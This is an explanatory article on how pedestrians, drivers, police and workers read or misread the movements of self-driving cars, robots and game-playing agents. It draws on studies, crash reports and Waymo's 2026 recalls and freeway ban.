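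Eye contact probably matters less than people believe. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people can see a driver through the windscreen. In typical light, more than 90% of them could not tell at 15 metres where the driver was looking, and could not see the driver at all at 30 metres. A car at 25 mph covers 15 metres in 1.3 seconds, so most pedestrians must decide whether to cross before they could make eye contact. A driver's face can help only when the car is close and slow, or has already stopped. If an empty driver's seat confuses pedestrians, it should do so in those situations.

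### Crossing in front of an empty driver's seat

For *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) disguised a driver as a car seat to make the car look driverless. The driver had trained to imitate an automated system, and 67 people encountered the car at a crosswalk or a traffic circle. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver, yet most encounters went smoothly. The exception was when the car moved into the crosswalk just as people were about to cross.

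The smooth encounters support the evidence on eye contact, since people managed without seeing a driver's face as long as the car moved as they expected. In the exception, people misread a car at the edge of the crosswalk as waiting for them. A visible driver looking the other way might have warned them.

This was a small proof of concept, and the hidden driver still had a person's reflexes and habits. Li, Currano and colleagues (2020) repeated the method in the Netherlands and added an online experiment with videos. On the street, people in groups looked at the apparently driverless car for longer than people on their own did, but looked at an ordinary car for less time than people on their own. In the online experiment, noticing that there was no driver was the only significant predictor of whether people believed the car drove itself. People who miss the empty seat will therefore tend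 to judge the car as if a person were driving, and they have little chance to notice their mistake if the AV has dark windows or the light is poor.

### Failed exchanges in 18 hours of video

*The Halting Problem* (Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen, 2023) studies how Waymo's self-driving cars and Tesla's driver-assistance system handle these exchanges. It examines sequences in depth from 18 hours of footage in 70 YouTube videos, according to a summary by the University of Copenhagen (2023). In the videos, the cars sometimes failed to yield to others, and sometimes failed to go when others yielded to them.

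A failure to go can tangle up both sides. Suppose that a driver and an AV reach a narrow junction together:

1. The driver slows down to let the AV go.
2. The AV detects a car that is still rolling towards the junction, and holds back.
3. The driver sees the AV holding back, assumes that it is giving way, and pulls forward.
4. The AV, which had just classified the other car as stopping, sets off too.
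5. Both brake, and they are back where they started.

Two human drivers can also misread each other, but one of them usually clears up the confusion with a wave. An automated vehicle can't wave, and the other driver may not know whether it would recognise one.

Pedestrians may think an AV will not yield because it brakes late. The software may have planned to stop from the beginning, but until the AV brakes, it approaches the crossing just like a car whose driver has decided not to stop. This is probably why the pedestrians described earlier hesitated while an AV turned left at a steady speed. Their mistake delayed them by only a few seconds, whereas pedestrians who wrongly believe that a car is yielding risk being hit.

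In his essay for The Conversation, Brown notes that self-driving cars tend to stop when something seems wrong, even if that leaves them blocking the road. To people waiting to cross, a stopped car seems to be letting them go first, but it may set off again once its software has resolved the problem. Its sensors ought to detect anyone who has walked in front of it by then, though that person is relying on the sensors without knowing it.

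The study is better evidence of how an exchange goes wrong than of how often current robotaxis make these mistakes. People chose which videos to upload, so the videos can't show how often any of this happens. Tesla's system also needed a supervising driver, who could step in. The software is several years old, and the companies have had time to fix specific faults.

### Reaching for one of two cups

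If people judge what a machine is about to do by its movement, engineers can try to design movement that people will read correctly. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish two senses of this, which can conflict. A *predictable* movement is the one an observer would expect if they already knew the robot's goal. A *legible* movement lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

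For example, a robot might reach for the right-hand one of two cups that stand 20 cm apart, with its hand starting 50 cm back, opposite the midpoint between them. The predictable path is a straight line, because people expect efficient movement. But for the first part of the reach, this line is hard to tell from the straight line to the left-hand cup, so a person who wants that cup has to wait.

If the hand swings out to the right, it is already in line with the right-hand cup a quarter of the way forward, and 5 cm beyond that line at halfway, before it curves back. Someone who knew the goal would not expect this detour. But the detour makes little sense as a way to reach the left-hand cup, so an observer can rule that cup out sooner.

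Dragan and colleagues formalise this with an observer who assumes that the robot avoids unnecessary effort. A goal becomes less likely the more wasteful the movement so far would have been as a way of reaching it. The hand starts equally far from both cups, so if effort is simply distance, all that counts is how far it still has to go to each. Write d(left) and d(right) for those distances in centimetres, and suppose that the odds on a cup double for every 2 cm by which the hand is nearer to it than to the other one. Then

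odds on the right-hand cup = 2^((d(left) − d(right))/2).

| Progress towards the cups | Observer's confidence in the right-hand cup, straight path | Confidence, exaggerated path |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way | 61% | 85% |
| Halfway | 78% | 97% |

The exaggerated path is about 55 cm long instead of 51, and the extra 4 cm lets an observer answer much earlier. The doubling rule is an assumption, and a more cautious observer would need longer on both paths but would still answer sooner on the exaggerated one.

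Dragan and colleagues tested the distinction with videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot and a person. Viewers stopped each video when they felt sure of the goal. They recognised the goal sooner from legible movements, but predictable movements were closer to what they had expected. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had people work alongside a robot and found that the collaboration was more fluent with legible than with predictable movement. In other work on generating legible movements, Dragan and Srinivasa restricted how far a robot may depart from the expected path, because a very exaggerated path no longer seems to lead to either cup.

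The equivalent on a road is a car that brakes earlier or harder than it needs to. At 50 km/h, a car braking gently at 2 m/s² needs 48 metres to stop, and after one second it has slowed only to about 43 km/h, which a pedestrian might not notice. At 4 m/s², it slows to about 36 km/h in the first second, which is much easier to notice.

But if it brakes harder from the same place, it stops after 24 metres, still 24 metres short of the crossing. It can stay there, which may confuse people nearby, or roll forward to the line. If it rolls forward, pedestrians could think it isn't yielding, or it could start moving just as they step out, as the car in the ghost-driver study did. A driver behind also has less time to react to hard braking.

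The cups are also an easier problem than a street because the observer knows there are only two goals, and only one person needs to understand the robot. A car has many possible next moves, and a pedestrian at the kerb, a cyclist alongside and a driver opposite all watch it from different angles. The pedestrian may understand why the car is slowing, while the driver mistakes it for an invitation to turn.

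### Lights that announce a yield

Some designers want to add an *external signal*, or eHMI (external human-machine interface), which is a light, text or sound on the outside of a vehicle that indicates to others what the vehicle is doing or about to do. Most experiments have tested these signals with one pedestrian and one car. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) compared their effects on pedestrians, drivers and cyclists.

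Forty people aged 21 to 30, mostly students in Germany, wore virtual-reality headsets while they walked across a road, drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and rode a stationary bicycle with a fan for wind. A band of cyan light around all four sides of the automated vehicle pulsed slowly to signal that the vehicle was yielding. Each person went through 18 scenes, which varied the person's role, whether the vehicle used the light, and how much other activity there was on the street.

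The scenes were ones in which it isn't obvious who goes first:

- The pedestrian waited to cross a two-lane road until an AV in the near lane stopped. Human-driven cars in the far lane did not stop.
- The driver wanted to turn left at a junction without signs, where German priority rules left each of three vehicles waiting for another. The AV opposite broke the deadlock by letting the participant go.
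- The cyclist rode straight on while AVs turned right across the cycle path and had to give way.

| Measure | Without the light | With the light |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (−3 to +3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Understanding of the AV (1 to 5) | 3.11 | 3.93 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.24 | 7.81 |
| Drivers' time before entering the junction | 15.1 s | 13.8 s |
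| Cyclists' time before entering the junction | 18.8 s | 20.2 s |

People in all three roles felt safer with the light, and the improvement in their ratings did not differ significantly between roles. But drivers entered the junction about 1.3 seconds sooner than without the light, cyclists about 1.4 seconds later, and pedestrians at about the same time, so the benefit is much clearer in the ratings than in how people moved.

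Drivers saved time in a deadlock, as expected, because a signal could resolve it. Colley and colleagues don't establish why the cyclists took longer, but the cyclists may have slowed down to look at the light. When pedestrians were crossing in front of them, cyclists noticed the AV about 3.4 seconds sooner if it had a light, and in two of the three kinds of scene they spent more of their time looking at it. The stationary bicycle's slow brakes could also have made people more careful.

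The experiment tested the light under ideal conditions. Every AV with a lit band was yielding to the participant, so the signal was never wrong and never meant for anyone else. Colley and colleagues write that they left the light's meaning unexplained to see whether it was intuitive, but the introductory text in their appendix told participants that the strip would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross. The results therefore show that people like a reliable signal they have been told about, but not that people would understand it without an explanation.

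Participants also complained that the light came on too late. It blinked only after the car had stopped completely, when the car's movement had already shown that it was yielding. Colley and colleagues recommend that cars signal three to five seconds before they arrive.

At 50 km/h that is 42 to 69 metres away. An earlier light is more useful to the person it is meant for, but more other people will see it. If an AV slows for a woman waiting on the right-hand kerb and switches on its light, the light may also be seen by a man on the opposite kerb, a cyclist about to pass the AV and a driver waiting to turn left across its path. Each could reasonably conclude that the car is letting *them* go. If the woman then waves the AV on, it may set off when the man is already in the road.

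The designers chose a pulsing band partly because it shows what the car is about to do without telling anyone how to respond. The message "this car is about to stop" is true for everyone who sees the light. But the introductory text explained the light as "this car is letting you cross", which can be true for only some of them, and people may well interpret it that way without any text. Colley and colleagues included some of these hazards. In one version of the driver's scene, cyclists with priority rode across the participant's path after the AV had given way. But they measured timing, gaze and opinions, not near-collisions, so their data can't show whether the light led people into danger. They list confusion among several road users as a topic for further research.

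A text display doesn't remove this problem, since everybody can read the same words. Text also has to be in a particular language, which is one reason Colley's team preferred a light. Labelling an AV to show that it is driving itself is a separate design choice.

### A robotaxi at a police traffic break

Software can misread people too. Californian police use a manoeuvre called a traffic break to hold back freeway traffic while somebody clears debris or a crash ahead. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more patrol cars join the freeway with their lights on and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. There is no sign telling drivers what to do. Hogan was confused when he first met a traffic break after moving to California, but he assumed that an officer swerving with flashing lights wanted him to stay behind.

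On Friday 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol (CHP) was holding traffic on Interstate 280 in the San Francisco area while officers cleared debris, and a driverless Waymo tried to get past. Accounts of the manoeuvre differ. Potter writes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the car approached a stopped line of traffic, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Barmann (2026) writes in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* that it tried to speed past two patrol cars in the fast lane and then to steer round an officer who swerved. Rivers (2026) adds in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. All three say the officers blocked it with their cars, and Potter reports that it then returned to the lane with the other traffic.

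Nobody outside Waymo knows how the software classified the scene. If it treated the patrol cars as slow traffic, the space beside them would have been an ordinary chance to overtake. Barmann asks whether a Waymo recognises police when their lights aren't flashing. A person who had never seen a traffic break could tell from the officers' behaviour that they wanted something, and guess what.

A traffic break normally works by signalling to drivers, and Hogan has seen one trooper control six lanes with a single car because everybody behind cooperated. The officers gave up on signalling to the Waymo and physically blocked it. Several used their cars as a barrier, and one swerved into the gap the Waymo was heading for. The CHP told NBC Bay Area that it had not been in contact with Waymo before or after the event, so the officers improvised without help from anyone who could have stopped the car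 remotely.

That solution is risky because an officer who swerves in front of a moving car relies on it to brake, much as a pedestrian does when stepping out in front of a robotaxi. It also distracts officers from the rest of the traffic. This was one improvised response to one car, so it doesn't show that the CHP has changed how it runs traffic breaks.

### Officers' hand signals

On 20 November, Waymo announced two recalls, one of them for intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. According to Rivers, both appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. These recalls are software updates and don't require the cars to be brought in. Waymo had already finished the update for hand-directed intersections on 6 November, the day of the traffic break.

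Waymo recalled self-driving cars that could fail to stay stopped after first stopping for hand signals. The recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily obstructed the officer.

A human driver stopped by an officer keeps waiting when a truck passes between them, because the order still holds while the officer is out of sight. The officer relies on this too. When a car stops at a raised hand, the officer can reasonably assume that the driver has understood, and turn to the traffic on the other side. With the faulty software, that assumption could be wrong, and the officer could not find out until the car moved.

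Waymo's cars had made a similar mistake with school buses, which American drivers must not pass while the red lights are flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the federal road-safety agency, describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a bus and then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. This may be partly because Waymo had also designed the cars not to hold up buses. In both cases the software first did the right thing, which would persuade a bystander, such as a parent watching a car stop for a school bus, that it would go on doing so.

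### The freeway ban

The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes. On 5 November, the day before the traffic break, three Waymos drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Rivers reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways, an order that became public on 17 November. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety", based on repeated incursions into construction zones where people were working. The DMV also cited the traffic break, but not as the stated ground for the ban. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets.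 It still provides more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets.

The company had already tried to fix this by pausing freeway rides in May 2026, after earlier incursions, and resuming them in late July with updated software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in June, gives two causes. The cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes drove into one because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A car with the second fault may have detected the zone, but nobody at the roadside could tell which fault a car had.

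Either fault is most dangerous for people who work behind traffic cones. They can turn their backs on traffic because they expect every driver to understand that the lane is closed, and Hogan warns that a robotaxi could come down a road they believe is shut. They could post a lookout or park a heavy truck across the lane, as the CHP officers did with their patrol cars, but only if they know about the risk. The DMV has instead put the burden on Waymo, which must provide evidence, before its cars return to the state's freeways, that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

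## Sudden stops and movements that people cannot anticipate

A driver behind a robotaxi that suddenly stops mid-block usually has no useful expectation of what it will do, unlike a road worker who trusts robotaxis, rightly or wrongly, to stay out of a closed lane. Whether the driver hits the robotaxi depends on how far back he was and how soon he brakes.

### The arithmetic of following

Suppose two cars travel at the same speed v and brake equally hard, but the second driver starts braking r seconds after the first. Once they brake, both cars need the same distance to stop. The follower travels an extra v × r metres before braking, and has only the gap between the cars to absorb it. If g is the time gap in seconds, the room left when both have stopped is

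v × (g − r).

The follower therefore avoids a collision only if the time gap is at least as long as the reaction time. (At city speeds, time headway is about a third of a second longer than the time gap.)

At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), a gap of 1.2 seconds is 16 metres. If both cars brake firmly at 6 m/s², a following driver who reacts in 1.0 second stops with 2.7 metres to spare. One who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 4.0 metres more than the gap allows and hits the car ahead at about 25 km/h.

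A driver who brakes late can recover by braking harder than the car ahead. If the leader brakes at 4 m/s² and the follower at 6 m/s², the driver who took 1.5 seconds to start braking stops with 3.5 metres to spare. *The effect of an occlusion-induced delay on braking behavior in critical situations* describes a simulator experiment that delayed drivers' braking by blocking their view for two seconds. The drivers compensated by braking harder, and the smallest gap between the cars hardly changed. But they knew they would have to brake, and in one condition the leader slowed at only 1.7 m/s², which left plenty of room to make up for the delay.

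Braking harder also gives the next driver a harder stop to cope with. Suppose a robotaxi brakes at 4 m/s² with a line of cars behind it, each 1.2 seconds from the next, and every driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to the car directly ahead. If each brakes just hard enough to avoid touching that car, the rates climb quickly:

| Position in the line | Braking needed |
|---|---|
| Robotaxi | 4.0 m/s² |
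| First car behind | 4.9 m/s² |
| Second car behind | 6.2 m/s² |
| Third car behind | 8.6 m/s² |
| Fourth car behind | 14.1 m/s² |

Ordinary cars can brake at up to about 8 m/s² on a good road, so the third car would probably hit the one ahead and the fourth certainly would. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) likewise attributes chain collisions to delays that add up from car to car. In the Denver crash, too, the second car behind the Waymo was the one that failed to stop.

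### How long drivers take to brake

Drivers react much faster when they expect an event. *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) summarises a review by Green (2000), which estimated reaction times of 0.70 to 0.75 seconds when drivers know exactly what is coming. The estimate rose to 1.25 seconds for common but unexpected events, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and 1.5 seconds for surprises, such as something moving suddenly into their path.

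Experiments with alert volunteers give times near the bottom of that range. In *EEG-based emergency braking intention detection during simulated driving*, ten drivers who braked repeatedly behind a simulated car took 0.76 seconds on average. In *Evaluation of Driver's Reaction Time Measured in Driving Simulator* (Čulík, Kalašová and Štefancová, 2022), 30 young drivers braked after 0.73 seconds when an animal unexpectedly ran out from behind a tree. But these drivers were concentrating on a test, and in the studies behind *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, which included driving on open roads, the average for an unexpected object was about 1.1 seconds.

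| Situation | Reaction time | Room left at 30 mph with a 1.2-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| Animal runs out in a simulator | 0.73 s | 6.3 m |
| Repeated braking behind a simulated car | 0.76 s | 5.9 m |
| Unexpected object, including on open roads | 1.1 s | 1.3 m |
| Green's estimate for a leader's brake lights | 1.25 s | 0.7 m short |
| Green's estimate for a surprise | 1.5 s | 4.0 m short |

An average also doesn't show how slow some responses are. One of the ten drivers in the simulated-car experiment once took 1.49 seconds to respond, despite knowing that the car ahead would keep braking. American road designers allow 2.5 seconds for a response, according to *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis*, so that roads suit nearly all drivers.

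Markkula and colleagues dispute the idea of a fixed reaction time. They analysed recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes involving cars, trucks and buses, and found that drivers typically began braking less than a second after the situation became urgent, and sooner when it was more urgent. They measured urgency by *looming*, which is how fast the image of the car ahead grows in the driver's eye relative to its size.

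Drivers' response to looming, the growth in the image of the car ahead, doesn't make surprise stops much safer, because looming takes time to build. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed, 16 metres apart, when the leader starts braking at 4 m/s². After one second the follower is closing at 4 m/s from 14 metres away, which puts a collision 3.5 seconds off at that closing speed. A driver who ignores the brake lights and responds promptly to the looming could still start braking 1.5 seconds or more after the leader did, and the gap needed to avoid a collision depends on that whole delay.

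People can follow at 1.2 seconds all day without hitting anyone, mostly because they see the reason for a stop before the car ahead brakes. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) gives the example of a driver who slows for a red light, anticipating that the car ahead will brake. "Response time" means little in such a case, and r in the formula is zero or even negative. A follower who can't see the reason for the stop has no such head start and needs their full reaction time.

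Drivers who expect the car ahead to stop can still misjudge how it will brake. In *Preventing Crashes in Mixed Traffic with Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Sharma, Talebpour and colleagues, 2020), 48 people followed a car along a simulated 30 mph road with a stop sign every 500 metres. In one scenario the lead car imitated an AV. It braked at a constant rate during each stop, but the rate varied between stops from 1 to 3.25 m/s². In the other scenario it copied the speeds of experienced human drivers. Participants' braking differed significantly from the lead car's when it imitated an AV, but not when it copied human drivers.

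That result is partly built into the design, because human drivers naturally brake like other human drivers. A mismatch is also harmless if the follower brakes earlier than the leader. But the result suggests that experience with human drivers is a poorer guide to how hard a machine will brake than to how hard a person will, even when everyone knows the vehicle has to stop.

### Why automated vehicles stop where people would not

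Some unexpected stops, including the one in Denver, happen because an automated vehicle follows traffic law exactly. Where local drivers roll through stop signs, a robotaxi that stops completely may surprise a driver behind it who is already looking left for a gap in traffic.

Automated vehicles also stop for things that the driver behind can't see or wouldn't think to look for. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two of its cars braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists were hurt in the resulting rear-end collisions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024) notes that both cars had braked for a road user who was not ahead of them. Drivers look further up the road to see why the car in front is stopping, but in these cases the reason was beside or behind the car.

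Reuters' *NHTSA closes probe into 258 Zoox vehicles* reports that the software braked unexpectedly when cyclists or motorcyclists were nearby or approaching fast. A rider approaching from behind could therefore have triggered the braking and then hit the car. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) reports four collisions to which the cars contributed, three of them with injuries. Zoox updated the software and recalled its fleet, stating that the cars may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision". If so, someone following the car could not have seen a reason for the stop, even with a perfect view.

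NHTSA also investigated Cruise, whose robotaxis protesters in San Francisco had targeted with traffic cones. ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise* reports that the agency analysed 7,632 instances of hard braking and found ten crashes with four injuries, or about one crash per 760 hard stops. Cruise recalled all 1,194 of its robotaxis in August 2024. The cars had sometimes braked hard because their software wrongly predicted what a vehicle close behind was about to do.

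Cruise maintained that its cars braked unexpectedly far less often than human drivers, according to NHTSA's chronology of the recall. That may be true, but a following driver's safety also depends on whether they can see the reason for a stop, which a count of hard stops does not measure. The problem continued after Cruise's recall. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) reports that hard braking has injured test drivers at both companies, whose job is to watch what the car does.

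### Two crashes after a green light

US rules require companies to report crashes involving their AVs to NHTSA, which publishes the companies' short accounts. These accounts don't establish fault, but they show how an unexpected stop can develop.

*Report 30270-13287* (2025) describes a crash in Austin in December 2025. A driverless Waymo was waiting in a queue at a red light with a pickup truck directly behind it. When the light turned green, the Waymo followed the traffic ahead for a short distance, then stopped because it had detected a possible emergency vehicle nearby. The pickup moved forward and hit the stationary Waymo. The passenger in the Waymo reported a minor injury, and the car was towed.

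*Report 30270-13957* (2026) describes a similar crash in San Francisco in February 2026. A Waymo in a left-turn lane moved off on green, then stopped to let oncoming traffic pass. The car that had been waiting behind it also moved off and hit it. The passenger again reported a minor injury.

Cars at a green light move slowly but close together. A driver three metres behind another car at 4 m/s has a time gap of 0.75 seconds, about as short as the best reaction times in the laboratory. He is safe only if the car ahead keeps going, which he has reason to expect because the light is green and the road is clear. He may also be looking at the signal or at oncoming traffic, though neither report mentions where the drivers were looking.

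The San Francisco stop was less strange than the Austin one. Human drivers turning left often start forward and then wait for oncoming cars, so the San Francisco driver could have foreseen it. In Austin, the pickup's driver may have had no sign of an emergency vehicle, and it is unclear from the report whether there was one. A careful human driver who heard a distant siren might also have stopped, but the driver behind might then have heard it too.

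Many rear-end crashes involve no surprise. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes one in Atlanta in September 2026, when a car pulled into a left-turn lane and hit a Waymo waiting there for a red light. Any driver could have anticipated a car stopped at a red light, so this crash is not evidence that AVs behave unpredictably. Counting every rear-end collision as a reaction to strange driving would overstate the problem.

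### When no path looks safe

Robots in crowds sometimes stop solely because of their own calculations. Trautman and Krause called this the *freezing robot problem* in 2010. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) quotes a definition in which, once the surroundings become complex enough, "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe", and the robot stops completely or makes unnecessary movements.

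One cause of sudden stops is that a robot's predictions about people become less certain the further ahead they reach. Suppose a robot needs a passage one metre wide and is about to go between two people standing three metres apart. If its planner allows for each of them to drift towards the middle at up to half a metre per second, the gap it plans for shrinks by a metre every second. After two seconds, only the metre the robot needs is left. If the robot takes three seconds to reach the gap, the planner treats the way as blocked, although both people may be standing still and willing to let it through.

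*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports earlier arguments that a robot can freeze in a dense crowd even if it knows exactly where everyone will walk. The paths people would take if the robot weren't there may leave no opening wide enough for it. A person gets through because others turn a shoulder or shorten a step. A robot's planner has to account for these adjustments, or the robot will stay stuck.

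*Frozone* (2020) presents a navigation method meant to keep a robot from depending on people to make room for it. The robot predicts where pedestrians are likely to block its route and steers around that area early. The method is designed only for moderate crowds of up to one person per square metre, and the paper notes that in denser crowds it is hard to avoid freezing altogether without people's help. People do not always give that help, as when a child stands in front of a delivery robot to see what it does.

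A complete freeze is the extreme case. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* cites one experiment in which robots performed three times worse as crowds thickened from 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which they did not freeze until the density reached 0.55. Below that level a robot may dawdle or hesitate, and the paper gives the example of an AV creeping across an intersection. Hesitation is probably harder for other people to deal with than a freeze, because they can walk around a robot that has stopped for good, but a hesitating one might move at any moment.

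### Beside an industrial robot

Industrial robots traditionally work behind barriers. A *collaborative robot*, or cobot, shares a workspace with a person, who has to reach past a moving arm and can't always tell where it will go next.

Koppenborg, Lungfiel and colleagues (2013), in *Auswirkung von Autonomie und Geschwindigkeit in der virtuellen Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration*, tested how a robot's unpredictable movements affect people's work. At the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, 28 people worked with a simulated robot arm in virtual reality. The robot presented workpieces for inspection and sorted them into containers on the participant's instructions, while the participant also did a separate production task. The arm repeated the same pattern for one group, but for the other it often changed direction and left its path, so that they could not foresee its movements. Everyone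 worked with the arm at both 75 and 140 centimetres per second.

People who could foresee the arm's path took 4.3 seconds on average to complete an inspection correctly, compared with 4.9 seconds for those who could not. People who could foresee the path also tended to do better on other performance measures, including the share of correct answers. But the difference in time narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055), and there was no difference on the production task.

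Participants reported a significantly higher workload with the fast arm, averaging 44.7 on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 40.7 with the slow one. Anxiety and the sense of danger showed the same pattern, but weakly. The team's 2017 journal article, *Effects of movement speed and predictability in human–robot collaboration*, likewise reports that less predictable paths lowered performance and faster movement raised workload and anxiety.

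IFA's *How should workplaces involving collaborative robots be designed?* (2013), which summarises this experiment and a companion study, reports that people's performance also suffers when the robot is too slow. It adds that people saw movements that were both fast and unpredictable as particularly dangerous.

A larger experiment found that speed affected people's feelings in the same way. In *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction* (Haney, Ammons and Choi, 2025), 56 people picked up five blue objects from a virtual table while a robot arm picked up five red ones. The objects were placed so that the human and robot arms had to cross. Each person did this 27 times, with robot arms of different sizes, speeds and numbers of joints.

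| Arm speed (degrees per second) | Surprise (1 to 6) | Fear (1 to 6) | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.19 | 1.18 | 38.2 |
| 120 | 1.37 | 1.33 | 40.8 |
| 180 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 47.5 |

Surprise and fear rose steadily with the arm's speed but stayed near the bottom of the scale, where 1 means "never", perhaps because the arm was only virtual. Speed had no significant effect on how long people took to finish, but the number of joints did. People took 15.4 seconds beside a seven-jointed arm, which moves more smoothly, and 16.3 seconds beside a stiffer one with five joints. Haney and colleagues did not vary predictability separately, so it isn't certain that people were faster because smoother movement is easier to predict.

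A robot that adapts to people can work better but seem less safe. *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms* compared a cobot that kept to one path with one that replanned its route whenever somebody was in the way. Replanning was more productive when people blocked the arm for several seconds, but participants ranked the fixed path as safer. The fixed-path cobot also moved more slowly, so its path may not be the only reason for the ranking. Still, the result fits the warning by Klein, Woods and colleagues about adaptable agents.

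In *Collaborative Meat Processing in Virtual Reality* (2018), people preferred a large robot that slowed gradually as it came towards them to one that approached quickly and slowed abruptly. Drivers behind a robotaxi would presumably also prefer gradual braking.

### Keeping away, slowing down and keeping watch

People who can't foresee a machine's next move can protect themselves most simply by keeping further away, as some residents of robotaxi cities already do. By leaving a gap of 2.0 seconds instead of 1.2, a driver at 30 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react can stop with 6.7 metres to spare. But if everyone left that gap, cars would pass a given point every 2.3 seconds instead of every 1.5, and a full lane would carry about a third fewer of them.

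Haney and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people walked more slowly when a robot was present. They warn that workers who feel unsafe may hesitate or suddenly change their movements, which could increase the risk of a collision.

People who watch a machine in case it moves unexpectedly have less attention for their own task. This may be why inspections took longer beside the unpredictable arm in the German experiment, though Koppenborg and colleagues did not record where people looked. On a road, the distraction can put others at risk, because a driver who watches a robotaxi closely in case it stops has less attention for the cyclist on his right.

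Practice reduces these effects. Over Haney's 27 trials, surprise, fear and workload fell, trust rose, and people moved their hands faster and finished sooner. The nine participants who had worked with robots before also moved their hands faster than the rest. Faster movement is good for output but may reduce the safety margin, since a fast hand hits a robot arm harder if the arm moves unexpectedly.

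Factory managers can help people anticipate a robot's movements by fixing its path, training the people who work beside it, and telling them before the shift when its program changes. Haney's participants had all worked in manufacturing, warehousing or a stockroom, and they had a ten-minute practice session before they started.

Passers-by must judge what a machine can do from how it looks. In *Remember me*, a study of a mobile industrial robot that could drive sideways, 32 of 82 participants noticed the sideways driving. Some found it interesting and efficient, while others found it irritating and hard to predict, partly because the wheels did not turn when the robot changed direction. People used to cars look at the wheels to see where a vehicle will go. A worker can learn in an afternoon that this robot's wheels are no guide, but someone who meets such a robot once, on a pavement, learns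 this only when it moves towards them.

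## Software agents as partners and competitors

A worker beside a robot can watch its arm, but people who play, trade or write with a software agent can judge it only by its moves, such as a card, a purchase or a line of text. Misreading these moves rarely injures anyone, and in many of these settings the person and the agent work towards the same result, so the person has no reason to exploit the agent. Researchers can therefore study how people learn what an agent's actions mean, and what they do when they can't work it out, without danger or exploitation affecting the results.

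### Conventions that only copies share

Many strong game-playing agents learned by *self-play*, or playing repeatedly with copies of themselves. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why this produces good opponents but poor partners. An agent playing against a person can safely assume that the person will play perfectly, because any mistake only helps the agent. In one example, an agent that expects 3 points gets 7 when the person blunders. When the two are on the same side, the same assumption hurts them both if the person makes a mistake. The agent aims for a result worth 8 to both, but the person doesn't make the matching move and they get 1.

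Even a partner who makes no mistakes can fail to coordinate with the agent, because there are often several equally good ways to cooperate. Suppose a game depends on ten conventions, such as who walks clockwise, and each has two versions that work equally well. Copies of one agent would agree on all ten, but two agents that learned separately and settled on their versions by chance would do so one time in 1,024.

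This problem is severe in the card game Hanabi. Players work together to stack cards of five colours in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own, and players can communicate only through a limited supply of hints, such as pointing out every red card in the partner's hand. Since hints are scarce, good players give them extra meanings. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that the newest card was safe to play, a meaning no person would guess.

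*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when they played together. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected later scores from the literature:

| Learned agent | Score with a copy of itself | Score with unfamiliar agents | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|
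| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | not reported |
| SAD with an extra training task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The scores come from experiments with different conditions, so small differences mean little. But all three agents scored about equally well when playing with copies of themselves, and even Other-Play, which was designed to work with unfamiliar partners, scored a third lower with a human partner.

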